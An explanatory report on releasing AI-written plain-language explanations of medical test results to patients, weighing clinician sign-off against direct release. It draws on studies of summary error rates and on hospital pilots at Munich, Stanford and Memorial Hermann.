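# Clinician review or direct release of AI-written explanations of medical results

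## What is being released, and who could approve it

An AI summary explains a medical result in everyday language. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes it from a finished radiology or pathology report or a set of laboratory values. Patients read it in a patient portal, the website or app that holds their medical record, such as Epic's MyChart. Language models make mistakes, so every hospital that offers these summaries has to decide whether a clinician reads each one before the patient does.

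Demand for AI-written explanations comes from the way doctors write. A radiologist writes the report in technical terms for the clinician who asked for the scan. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) notes that in most settings workload makes it impractical for the radiologist to write a second version for the patient. A language model can produce that version in seconds. In the studies the paper pooled, patients rated the original reports 2.16 on average for understandability and the rewritten ones 4.04, on a type of scale that usually runs from 1 to 5.

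### From the scan to the patient

Take an invented case. A woman with a cough that will not go away has a CT scan of her chest. A radiologist reads the images, dictates a report and signs it. This signed document is the source report:

> CT chest without contrast. Indication: persistent cough. Comparison: none. Findings: 6 mm solid nodule, right upper lobe. Mild emphysema. No pleural effusion. No lymphadenopathy. Impression: Indeterminate 6 mm right upper lobe nodule. Recommend follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months.

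The signature sends the report to the portal and to the ordering clinician, meaning the doctor or other professional who requested the test and manages the patient. It can also set off the language model, which takes the text of the report and writes something like this, for display beside the original:

> Your CT scan shows a small spot, about 6 millimeters wide, in the upper part of your right lung. The scan cannot show for certain what the spot is. Most spots this small are harmless. The radiologist recommends another scan in 6 to 12 months. You also have mild emphysema, which means some of the tiny air sacs in your lungs are damaged. There is no fluid around your lungs, and your lymph nodes are not swollen.

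All of this restates the source report except the third sentence. The radiologist wrote nothing about how often such spots turn out to be harmless, so that sentence is an unsupported addition, which people in the field often call a hallucination. It is true and kind for most patients. But suppose surgeons removed a cancer from this woman's kidney four years ago, and the report doesn't mention it. A new lung nodule would then mean something different, and the same sentence would be a clinically significant error, one that could change what she believes about the diagnosis, its severity or the next step. The model worked only from the report's text, without the images, and the radiologist's report remains the official record, as the American College of Radiology tells patients in its handout *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*.

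Pathology works in much the same way, with a pathologist signing the report. Routine blood tests differ because they often provide only numbers and reference ranges, with no narrative for the model to rewrite. The model then has to interpret the results itself, and the reviewer has no specialist's interpretation to check it against.

### The result is already in the portal

In the United States, patients can usually open the source report before anyone has had time to review a summary of it, because of federal rules against information blocking. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote these rules under the 21st Century Cures Act, and they have applied since April 2021. They prohibit practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an exception covers it. ONC's *When would a delay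 in fulfilling a request for access* (2021) gives as a likely violation a policy of holding laboratory results "for any period of time" so that the ordering clinician can review them first. Hospitals have no duty to release results that nobody has requested, according to ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021). But if a patient logs in and finds a finished result missing, the delay is probably prohibited, and many hospitals now release all results as soon as they are final. ONC proposed changes to these rules but postponed a decision, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), so the current rules remain in force.

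Some results can be delayed. Since September 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith, Texas has required portals to hold certain results until the third day after they are final. The rule covers radiology and pathology reports with a reasonable likelihood of showing a malignancy, and tests that may reveal a genetic marker. Two Texas hospitals could well disagree about whether an indeterminate 6 mm nodule qualifies. Kentucky and California also permit delays, and *Virginia's EHR law*, from the College of American Pathologists, describes a similar 72-hour window that the governor signed into law in April 2026. Patients may also ask the hospital to wait, for instance until the clinician has looked at the result, and ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release* (2022) treats honoring such a request as generally acceptable. In all these cases, which are a minority of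 results, a clinician can check an AI summary while the source report is on hold, so the check doesn't make the patient wait longer.

Patients often open their results soon after release. In *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied access to radiology reports after the Mayo Clinic dropped a 36-hour hold on them in January 2022. Among outpatients who opened their report within a day of its release, the median wait was 1.1 hours, and 0.4 hours for those under 30. An earlier study led by Pollock, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), found that patients opened 44.0 percent of reports before the ordering clinician did, up from 18.5 percent.

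National figures show the same pattern. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, by Richwine, Steitz and Everson, found that 58 percent of patients with a recent test had seen results in the portal before hearing from their clinician. A New York University team put the figure at 68.6 percent, according to Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026). Both figures come from the same 2024 survey, but Richwine and her co-authors counted everyone who had had a test, while the New York team counted only people whose providers had offered them online access. Of the patients who looked early, 66 percent said they understood the results and what they meant for their care "well" or "very well".

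Holding an AI summary for review therefore delays the explanation but not the result. The woman with the nodule reads "indeterminate" on her phone an hour after the radiologist signs, and she has only that word until a clinician approves the plainer version. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which the median delay before patients received the simplified report was between about three and four days.

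Some patients find their own explanation in the meantime. KFF Health News reports that a 76-year-old in Milwaukee asked her doctor about a high carbon dioxide value and a low anion gap in her blood tests, then put the results into the chatbot Claude while she waited for a reply. Morris Panner, president of the imaging-software company Intelerad, told Hardner (2026, *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First*) that he did much the same with a report on his own scan. So a late but reviewed summary often competes with an immediate answer from a chatbot that nobody at the hospital has tested.

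The rule that requires the source report to be released probably does not require the same of the unreviewed summary. In *Is non-final clinical information, such as draft clinical notes* (2021), ONC accepts that drafts and unconfirmed laboratory results may not be fit to release until they are final, unless someone is already using them to make decisions about the patient's care. An AI summary awaiting approval looks very much like a draft. However, ONC gave that answer in January 2021 and did not have AI-written text in mind.

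### Four release designs

Hospitals can release AI summaries in four ways. Two require sign-off, meaning a named clinician reads the summary, edits it if needed and approves it before the patient can see it. These two differ in which clinician signs off.

If the radiologist signs off on the summary, the person who wrote the source report also checks the rewrite. The model produces its text when the report is finished, and the radiologist compares the two, ideally with the images still on the screen. If this happens in the same sitting, the report and summary can reach the portal together without delay. If the summaries wait until the end of the shift, the report is released first, without its summary. Radiologists disagree about whether explaining results to patients is their job. Panner told Hardner that he could start "a pretty great debate" on the subject at dinner with five radiologists,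 some of whom see a radiologist as the "doctor's doctor".

Sign-off by the ordering clinician comes later in the chain. The result arrives in the clinician's inbox with a draft explanation attached. The clinician reads both, corrects the draft and sends it, usually as a message under his or her own name. Armitage (2025) reported in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* that Stanford Health Care introduced such a tool for its physicians in January 2025. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, says its clinicians do the same with Art, an assistant built into Epic's record software that drafts notes on laboratory and imaging results. An ordering clinician who knows about the kidney cancer would delete the sentence on harmless spots, but the patient may well have read the source report before the clinician opens the inbox.

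With direct release, the radiologist signs the source report, the model rewrites it, and the summary appears in the portal within minutes, without any clinician having seen it. The radiologist has approved the report, including its diagnosis, but nobody has approved the rewritten version. The hospital may run an automated checker, usually another language model, to compare each summary with its source report and flag discrepancies, and may withhold summaries that fail. Clinicians may not learn what a summary said until the patient calls one of them about it.

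In partial review, the software follows a stated rule to send some summaries to a clinician and release the rest automatically. For example, a hospital might release the summary of any normal chest X-ray at once and send every summary that mentions a follow-up scan to the ordering clinician. The woman's summary would then wait for the clinician to read it, while the man scanned after her, whose X-ray was clear, would get his immediately. The rule could also be based on the type of test or on what the automated checker flags. Under any such rule, a summary wrongly sorted for automatic release goes out without a clinician having read it.

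### Summaries and chat answers

All four designs assume a fixed summary, meaning a single text made from one report before the patient opens the summary. A clinician can read the text, a researcher can count its errors, and the hospital can keep an exact copy of what the patient saw.

Portals now also offer AI assistants. Epic launched one called Emmie in August 2025 to help patients navigate MyChart, and has since added a conversational version, Ask Emmie, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. Reid Health (2026) announced in May that it was the second health system in the country to launch Emmie as a round-the-clock assistant for questions about a patient's own care. Epic says the assistant can draw on visit notes, laboratory results and past messages, and can ask follow-up questions.

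A clinician cannot approve a chat assistant's answer in advance, because the assistant writes it only after the patient asks a question. The woman with the nodule might ask whether the spot is cancer, and then whether it matters that her father smoked. The assistant bases each reply on her wording and whatever it retrieves from her record. A clinician could in principle approve every reply before it appears, but the delay would mean it was no longer a chat. Otherwise, the hospital can only test the assistant on sample questions before launch and read conversations afterwards. An assistant that finds the old kidney cancer in her chart could give her a better answer than the fixed summary did, but it also has far more material to misread.

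A hospital cannot use the evidence on fixed summaries to justify using a chatbot. Alabed and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with chatbot dialogues, and Naidu and colleagues excluded patients' direct, unsupervised use of language models. When a portal puts a chat box under a reviewed summary, the summary has sign-off, but the chatbot's replies are released directly to the patient.

### What a hospital needs to know

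The choice of design depends first on the error rate. Alabed and colleagues estimate that 0.9 percent of rewritten reports contain clinically significant errors, based on only two studies. The choice then depends on the catch rate, which is the share of erroneous summaries that a reviewer notices and corrects before release, and on how long review takes.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a week, 9 of which contain a clinically significant error, and each review takes one minute. Reviewing them all takes clinicians nearly 17 hours. If reviewers catch two errors in three, they stop 6 bad summaries and let 3 through. If they catch one in three, they stop only 3 in the same amount of time. The review time and catch rates are assumptions, and the catch rate is the more worrying one because a person who has just read a hundred correct summaries may not read the next one closely, a tendency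 known as automation bias.

The calculation should also include delay, which falls mostly on patients who gain nothing from the review. In the example, 991 people a week wait for a clinician to approve a text with no serious error. Partial review is meant to spare most of them the wait, but how well it works depends on how reliably its rule selects the other 9, whose texts do contain a serious error.

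Measurement can't settle who is responsible if an explanation leads to harm. Suppose the woman reads that most spots this small are harmless and skips the follow-up scan, but the nodule turns out to be cancer that has spread from her kidney. If sign-off was required, a named clinician approved the sentence she relied on. Under direct release, no clinician read it, so she would have to hold responsible the hospital that switched the system on or the company that sold it.

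## How often unreviewed summaries are wrong

About 7 in 100 AI summaries of radiology reports contain an error, and about 1 in 100 contains a clinically significant one. These pooled figures from Alabed and colleagues are the best starting point a hospital has, but the results of individual tests vary widely. Researchers found no harmful errors in some tests, but found potentially harmful conclusions in more than a third of the summaries in an early test of ChatGPT. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted as an error, though the model and the kind of report also matter.

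### Kinds of error

The table shows the main kinds of error on the invented chest CT of the woman with the cough.

| Kind of error | Source report | Faulty AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "right upper lobe" | "There is a small spot in your left lung." |
| Omission | "Recommend follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months" | No mention of another scan |
| Unsupported addition | Nothing about specialists | "You should see a lung specialist within two weeks." |
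| Changed certainty | "Indeterminate" | "The spot is benign." |
| Changed severity | "Mild emphysema" | "Emphysema has badly damaged your lungs." |
| Misplaced emphasis | The nodule leads the impression | Four sentences on emphysema, then "There is also a tiny spot." |

She couldn't detect any of these errors from the summary alone. The missing follow-up scan is probably the most dangerous, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The kinds of error also overlap. For example, the unsupported sentence in her original summary, "Most spots this small are harmless", makes an uncertain finding sound safer than the radiologist did.

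Real rewrites contain the same mistakes. In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, radiologists marked up rewrites from an early version of ChatGPT. One source report used "DD" (differential diagnosis) to introduce a possibility that the radiologist wanted to keep open. ChatGPT misread it as the final diagnosis and wrote that a mass was a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Another rewrite called a growing mass of up to 22 mm "small".

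Some models also produce incoherent text, which patients can at least notice. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), a team at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid found fragmented sentences and abrupt jumps in the output of four families of small language models, along with invented content and missing clinical details.

Emphasis is harder to judge, because a summary can mislead the patient even when every sentence in it is true. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025) describes a University of Colorado test in which four neuroradiologists each checked the same 30 summaries, which GPT-4 had written in October 2023 from brain, neck and spine reports. The neuroradiologists found no fabricated findings and noted missing information in only 5 percent of their 120 assessments.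 But in 18 percent they thought the summary played down an important finding, and in 12 percent that it played up an unimportant one.

One summary called a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck". Another described a brain volume at the 6th percentile as "a bit below average". Summaries made blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots sound less serious than they were, and gave mild sinus disease and kidney cysts more attention than they deserved. In 10 percent of the assessments, the neuroradiologist thought the summary might lead a patient to a wrong conclusion about the report.

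Four patient volunteers also wrote down what they thought was the main point, first after reading the source report and again after reading the summary. Their answers matched the radiologist's 60 percent of the time after the report alone and 74 percent after the summary. In 6 percent of cases the summary made their answer worse. Four volunteers is a very small sample, but this is the right comparison for a hospital to make, because patients have the source report anyway and often misread it. Even an imperfect summary can leave them better informed on average.

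### The pooled estimate

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies from 2022 to 2025, covering 12,922 simplified reports. Only 17 of the studies assessed errors. From 13 of those, they estimated that 7.2 percent of summaries contain wrong, missing or invented information (confidence interval 5.1 to 10.0 percent). The 13 studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5 percent. The pooled estimate is higher because the method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would, and the small studies evidently had higher error rates.

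The 0.9 percent figure for clinically significant errors comes from two studies, in which researchers found 38 such errors among 4,037 reports. Its confidence interval is narrow, at 0.6 to 1.5 percent, but a hospital can infer very little from two studies about how the rate would change with a different model or in a different department. A hospital also can't divide this figure by the overall error rate and conclude that one error in eight is serious, because the two rates come from different sets of studies.

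Most of the research relies on clinicians' ratings instead of error counts. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave the summaries an average of 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. The averages were lower for fitness to release (3.93) and freedom from potential harm (3.79). Individual studies' averages for harm ranged from 2.50 to 4.86. Only three studies asked about release and six about harm, so the lower scores may partly reflect which studies asked.

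The gap makes sense. A summary that gets nine findings right but leaves out the follow-up scan is mostly accurate but unfit to send. Averages also hide rare errors. If a clinician rates 99 summaries 5 and one dangerous summary 1, the average is 4.96.

None of the 38 studies evaluated real-world use. Most were small, single-center studies, and 35 of the 38 tested OpenAI's GPT models. The 0.9 percent is therefore an estimate for mostly older GPT models under research conditions, and it may be too high or too low for any system a hospital can buy today.

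### What radiologists corrected in Munich

A trial at the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich came closer to ordinary practice. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, Prucker and colleagues (2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having a routine CT scan to check whether their disease had changed. They assigned patients alternately to receive the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that the hospital ran on its own computers. A radiologist reviewed every simplified version and corrected the mistakes before the patient saw it.

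The review therefore shows what these patients would have received under direct release. Radiologists found factual errors in 6 of the 100 simplified reports and rated 4 of them as severe. They also found omissions in 7 reports, 4 of them severe, and inappropriate additions in 3, none severe. Between 4 and 8 of the simplified reports had a severe fault, depending on how many had both a severe error and a severe omission.

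That is at least four times the pooled rate. A hospital producing 1,000 summaries a week would have to catch 40 to 80 seriously faulty ones instead of 9. A sample of 100 gives only a loose estimate, since 4 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from under 2 to nearly 10 percent. Cancer follow-up reports are also hard to summarize because they compare many findings with earlier scans, and a mistake about whether a tumor has grown is almost always serious. A hospital that summarizes mostly normal chest X-rays should expect a lower rate.

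The corrected summaries cut median reading time from 7 minutes to 2, and 80 percent of patients found them easy to understand, compared with 9 percent for the standard report, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025).

The university's announcement also includes a sample of Llama's work as an example of good simplification. The radiologist had noted a small pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. Llama's version mentioned the fluid and added "This is a common finding". Nothing in the quoted part of the radiologist's report supports that, and in a patient with cancer, fluid around the heart can occasionally mean that the disease has spread there. Stricter readers would have marked the sentence as an unsupported addition, and they would probably have found a rate of additions well above 3 percent in the trial.

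### The Stanford stress test

Paschali's team at Stanford tested models by making known changes to source reports and checking whether the summaries reflected them. If a radiologist's "mild" becomes "severe", the summary should become more worrying too.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, started with 13,801 CT and MRI reports and used only the impression, the short conclusion that the radiologist writes at the end. They altered it in two ways:

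- Term substitution swaps important words for others with a different meaning, using a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. It can also change measurements. At the lowest level the software changed one term, and at the highest up to 16.
- Impression removal deletes the conclusions with the most medical terms in them, either one or up to three. If there is only one conclusion, it deletes a sentence or a word.

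In the woman's report, term substitution might change the nodule's location from the upper lobe to the lower. Impression removal would probably delete the sentence about the nodule, leaving a recommendation for another scan with no stated reason.

The researchers then drew 300 reports at random. Six models summarized the original and the altered version of each, once with a detailed prompt and once with a one-sentence prompt. Three levels of substitution and two of removal brought the total to 18,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-5, which was not one of the six, judged the summaries. It first listed the findings in each text with their location, severity and certainty. Then it scored the summary of the altered report on four points: whether it kept the facts the researchers had left unchanged, reflected the ones they had changed, preserved the degree of certainty, and added anything new.

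GPT-5-mini did best overall, but its summaries still failed to reflect 23.7 percent of the swaps involving anatomical terms, 22.3 percent of those involving certainty words and 21.2 percent of those involving descriptors such as "substantial", compared with only 8.1 percent for disease names. "Suspicious" was among the worst words, missed in 24 of 46 swaps.

In one miss, the researchers had changed mildly enlarged lymph nodes in a report to markedly enlarged ones. The summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of the six models, mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", so a patient would have read the same description with either version of the report.

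This part of the study probably applies to ordinary reports too, since a model that drops "marked" from an altered report would likely drop it from a genuine one. The exact percentages are less certain. The software counted a miss whenever the swapped term was absent from GPT-5's list of differences, so some misses may be GPT-5's errors rather than the tested model's. The pattern is still worrying for patients like the woman with the nodule, whose report depends on words such as "indeterminate" and "mild".

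### Additions in altered reports

The study's most alarming results are its rates of unsupported additions. After term substitution, GPT-5 found them in 28 to 30 percent of GPT-5-mini's summaries, 35 to 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 41 to 42 percent of those by MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The rate exceeded 60 percent for two of the smaller open models. These percentages are not estimates of the share of a hospital's patients who would receive false information.

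The models were summarizing damaged reports, and an impression with 16 swapped terms can contradict itself. A model may explain, hedge or fill gaps in such a report in ways it wouldn't with a coherent one. When the researchers deleted conclusions instead of swapping terms, GPT-5-mini's rate fell to between 14 and 18 percent. The models also summarized the original reports, but the scores cover only the summaries of the altered ones, so the study gives no rate for undamaged reports.

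Paschali and colleagues also used a broad definition, counting any finding, description or recommendation that was absent from the impression, whether or not it was true or could do harm. "Most spots this small are harmless" would count, and a closing line telling the patient to discuss the results with her doctor might too.

Two radiology residents read 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries to see what the additions were. In 66 of them, at least two of the three assessors (the residents and GPT-5) found an addition. The researchers sorted the 100 additions in those 66 summaries into the types shown here, with invented examples for the chest CT.

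| Type of addition | Number | How it might read in the woman's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up recommendation | 45 | "Ask your doctor about a biopsy." |
| Reasoning | 15 | "An old infection may have caused the spot." |
| Confidence qualifier | 12 | "The spot is very likely nothing serious." |
| Detail | 11 | "Your airways look clear." |
| Descriptor | 9 | "The spot has smooth edges." |
| Location | 6 | "It lies close to the chest wall." |
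| Disease | 2 | "You also have bronchitis." |

Only two of the 100 were invented diseases and none was invented anatomy, which is better than a reader would expect from the headline rates. Nearly half were recommendations. Some of these will be harmless, but advice to ask about a biopsy could frighten a patient whose radiologist wanted only another scan in six months, and her doctor would have to explain where the advice came from.

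The 66 flagged summaries are 63 percent of the 105, about twice the rate that GPT-5 found for the same model and prompt after term substitution. The two residents also agreed poorly about what counted as an addition, scoring 0.46 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with each of them slightly better than they agreed with each other. The measured error rate for additions therefore depends heavily on who judges the summaries.

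Models add much less to a report when they don't have to explain it. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes an open model that copied finished reports into standard templates for use by professionals. Residents flagged unsupported content in 1.0 percent of 513 X-ray reports and 1.5 percent of 407 CT reports. A summary for patients has to include explanations the radiologist didn't write, such as what emphysema is, so the model must add something, though how much it adds can vary.

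### Why the rates differ

A set of summaries can have a low or high error rate depending on whether minor omissions count as errors. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, from June 2026, radiologists judged 97 of 100 simplified colorectal cancer CT reports accurate. Of the other three, one described thickening after surgery as a return of the cancer, one described thickening of the bladder wall as progression of the disease, and one wrongly indicated that the patient had already had an operation.

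But 39 percent of the summaries left out minor incidental findings, so the error rate is 3 percent if only inaccuracies count and around 40 percent if every omission counts too. The researchers classed all these omissions as having little clinical impact. However, the omissions included incidental lung lesions in 6 percent of reports, which a patient might well want to hear about. An incidental 6 mm nodule on a bowel cancer scan could easily end up in this group.

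The error rate also depends on the model. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (2026), Proff, Salam and colleagues gave three models the same prompt and the same 60 invented reports at University Hospital Bonn. Two radiologists looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as naming a primary liver cancer where the report described metastases. They found such errors in 10 percent of Mixtral's summaries, 8.3 percent of Llama 3's and none of GPT-4o's. With only 60 summaries, GPT-4o's true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

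Hospitals like open models such as Mixtral and Llama 3 because they can run them on their own servers without sending patient data to an outside company, but in the Bonn study these models made more dangerous errors. The 21 laypeople who rated the summaries had no way of knowing about the errors. They found Llama 3's summaries nearly as easy to understand as GPT-4o's, at 4.3 against 4.4 out of 5, so good ratings from patients don't show that a model is accurate.

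The wording of a prompt can also make errors more likely. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* describes Rads-Lit, whose developers tried 79 prompts in search of the lowest reading level. They chose one that told the model to interpret the finding at a fifth-grade level, and two radiologists judged its output accurate 85 percent of the time. That is lower than in most of the other tests. A ten-year-old's vocabulary has few words for degrees of doubt, and telling the model to "interpret" encourages it to go beyond the text.

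Length and subject have less predictable effects. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* compared short and full-length summaries at a cancer center. Radiologists rated the short version more factually correct for lung cancer reports, but not for colorectal cancer reports.

How much the model has to interpret seems to matter more. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, from May 2026, reports 98 percent accuracy on factual tasks and 82 percent on interpretive ones. The models were also confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 in 93.8 percent of its safety-critical errors, so a hospital can't rely on the model's confidence ratings to find the bad summaries.

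### Newer models

Research on AI summaries lags well behind the models on sale. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) appeared in November 2026, but ChatGPT had written the summaries it evaluated almost three years earlier, on February 1, 2024, using GPT-4. Twenty physicians each assessed ten summaries of at most 50 words. They called the summary potentially misleading in 10.5 percent of assessments but found no major errors, such as leaving out which breast the finding was in.

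Another paper from the same month, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, reports favorable ratings from senior orthopedic surgeons, but its researchers warn that such ratings do not demonstrate clinical safety. Even Paschali and colleagues, who tested some of the more recent models, ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025.

Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes. In the early ChatGPT test, radiologists marked incorrect passages in 51 percent of the rewrites, missing information in 22 percent and potentially harmful conclusions in 36 percent. In the pooled studies, clinicians rated GPT-3.5's accuracy at 4.09 and GPT-4's at 4.77. Plain factual errors, such as taking "DD" for a diagnosis, are probably less common now than in most published studies.

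Additions and lost nuance may not have declined as quickly, because they come partly from the task itself. GPT-5-mini made few mistakes about diseases but still lost about a fifth of the changed descriptors.

A hospital that wants to know its own system's error rate has to measure it, and because serious errors are rare, this takes many summaries. If clinicians check 300 summaries and find no clinically significant errors, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. The sample has to resemble what the system will handle, including cancer follow-ups as well as clear chest X-rays, and the clinicians need to agree beforehand on whether a sentence like "This is a common finding" counts as an error.

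### Pathology and laboratory results

There is much less evidence on pathology, and some of it comes from fictional reports. For *Bridging the gap*, researchers invented 35 prostate biopsy reports based on cancer guidelines and had GPT-4 explain them. Five urologists and five pathologists rated the explanations mostly accurate and complete, and the pathologists saw no severe potential for harm in any of them. For *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, nine urologists from five countries rated the older GPT-3.5's rewrites of sample reports from a hospital's templates.

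Invented reports lack the addenda, hedged wording and unusual diagnoses that appear in real pathology reports and that a model is more likely to get wrong. Both studies also cover only one cancer, with a well-known grading system, so a hospital can't use either to estimate the error rate for its own pathology reports.

For laboratory results, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested the more recent models ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two experts scored their answers to 100 written cases on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. But the models were answering a doctor's questions about a described case, whereas a portal summary has to explain a few numbers to a patient, often without a case description.

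In radiology, accuracy fell from 98 percent on factual tasks to 82 percent on interpretive ones. This suggests that laboratory summaries could have more errors than radiology summaries, because they consist mostly of interpretation. Suppose the woman's blood test shows a potassium level just above the normal range. The model might write that a slightly high value is common and often means nothing, which is true for many patients. But this could be dangerously wrong if she has kidney disease or takes certain blood pressure drugs, and the test result alone would not show either.

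## Sign-off by the ordering clinician or by the radiologist

Stanford Health Care and Memorial Hermann both ask the ordering clinician to approve AI summaries. In a study at Emory University, radiologists approved them instead. Ordering clinicians and radiologists know different things about the patient and work in different software. These differences affect which mistakes they are likely to notice and whether they read the summary at all.

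### From the inbox to the patient

Epic delivers test results to clinicians in In Basket, an inbox that also collects patients' messages, prescription requests and notes from colleagues. Details vary between hospitals, but when the report on the woman's lung nodule arrives there, her doctor might handle it like this:

1. He clicks on the result and reads the radiologist's report.
2. The software sends the report to a language model with standing instructions about tone and length. Within seconds, a draft appears in the box where he would otherwise type a comment.
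3. He compares the draft with the report. Remembering the kidney cancer, he deletes "Most spots this small are harmless" and adds that his office will book the follow-up scan.
4. He clicks to send the comment, which appears beside the report in the portal. The woman gets a notification on her phone.
5. He marks the result as reviewed, and it leaves his inbox.

The doctor can delete the draft and write their own comment, or mark the result as reviewed without commenting.

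Blood tests are more complicated because one order can cover several tests that finish at different times. The ordering clinician might comment on a normal blood count in the morning, but by the afternoon the kidney results have arrived and the software has written a new draft covering both.

### The Stanford pilots

Stanford built its own tool of this kind, which drafts comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results. Armitage describes two pilots, both using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. In the first, 10 primary care physicians used the tool for a month. The developers revised it based on their feedback, and in the second pilot 24 physicians used it for two months. A physician read every draft before it went to a patient and was free to ignore it.

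In CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says the initial pilot group had about 40 physicians. About half of them used the tool consistently, and the others wrote their own comments or none. Sharp considers this a success because the physicians who use the tool say they value it. By June 2025, about 300 primary care providers were using it. But a hospital that wants every patient to get an explanation should expect many drafts to go unused.

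For *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) invited primary care clinicians from Stanford's faculty and community practices to try the tool between January 13 and March 31, 2025, and surveyed them about it after four or eight weeks. Of the 244 who used it at least once, 93 replied. Half of the respondents had practiced for at least 15 years since their training.

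| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 85% |
| I expect to use it long term | 83% |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 72% |
| It gives higher-quality explanations | 72% |
| It makes me more efficient | 71% |
| It is useful for imaging results | 63% |
| I use it frequently | 58% |
| It is ready for broad use | 54% |
| I feel motivated to send comments more often | 42% |

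These percentages are probably too favorable to the tool, because people who gave up on it had less reason to answer the survey. The 77 respondents who expected to keep using it were 83 percent of those who replied but only 32 percent of everyone who tried it.

Far more respondents found the tool easy to use than thought it ready for wider use, apparently because of concerns about its accuracy and completeness. Shah and colleagues divided respondents' written comments into phrases and sorted them by theme. Of the 16 phrases about accuracy, 13 were negative, as were 6 of the 11 about completeness. One clinician wrote that there were "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed".

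Stanford chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was fast, followed instructions well and wrote drafts that resembled clinicians' own comments. Shah and colleagues don't list accuracy among the reasons.

Another clinician disliked the phrase "this is common for your age". It closely resembles "This is a common finding", which Llama added to the Munich report about fluid around the heart. A reviewer has to decide whether such a phrase is true of the patient, which takes more thought than checking a measurement.

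Some clinicians had practical objections. Six of the seven phrases about length were negative, and one clinician complained that the drafts didn't sound like "me". The software also rewrote a comment whenever new results arrived on the same order, so it annotated work that the clinician had already finished. Another clinician already used a dotphrase, a stock text inserted by typing a short code, and found the AI slower.

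Others praised the tool. One said the drafts touched on every result, including those "which I often used to skip". Another found them more complete and empathetic than the comments he or she used to write. If patients would otherwise get a hurried line or no comment, an imperfect AI draft that the clinician corrects may still be better for them.

More respondents found the tool useful for laboratory results than for imaging, yet all three phrases specifically about laboratory results were negative, while those about imaging were mostly positive. Respondents probably found it useful for laboratory results because primary care clinicians handle so many blood tests that even a draft that needs correcting can save them a lot of typing. This doesn't mean the model interprets blood tests better than it rewrites radiology reports.

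Clinicians also asked for drafts that took account of recent visit notes. If the model had those notes, its draft might mention the woman's kidney cancer and leave out the reassurance. But the doctor would then have to check the draft against the notes as well as the report, and a mistake that came from an old note would be harder to trace.

Respondents estimated that the tool saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, with individual estimates ranging from 5.0 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. The survey shows that many clinicians are willing to review drafts, but not how well they review them, because the researchers collected opinions and did not count the errors in the drafts or the corrections clinicians made.

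Only two phrases in the survey concerned pathology specifically, and one came from a clinician who hadn't used the tool on enough pathology results to judge. Stanford has since extended its trial to dermatology and gastroenterology, where Sharp thinks it could be useful for common, fairly repetitive results such as colon polyps and simple skin excisions. As of June 2025, Stanford had not tried it in oncology or hematology, where pathology reports are more complex. Sharp told CAP Today that the pathology department would help adjust the model's instructions. This lets pathologists improve many drafts at once without approving each one, but only the ordering clinician checks each summary.

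### Memorial Hermann's figures

Hospitals with Epic can use its Art tool, which does much the same job, instead of building their own. Memorial Hermann (2026) tried it in its innovation clinic in December 2025 and then expanded it across the health system. By September 2026, Art had helped clinicians write more than 55,000 messages to patients.

The health system reports that patients sent 32 percent fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started from Art's draft. It also reports that clinicians saved an average of nine seconds per comment, which is less time than most people need to read a summary as long as the woman's.

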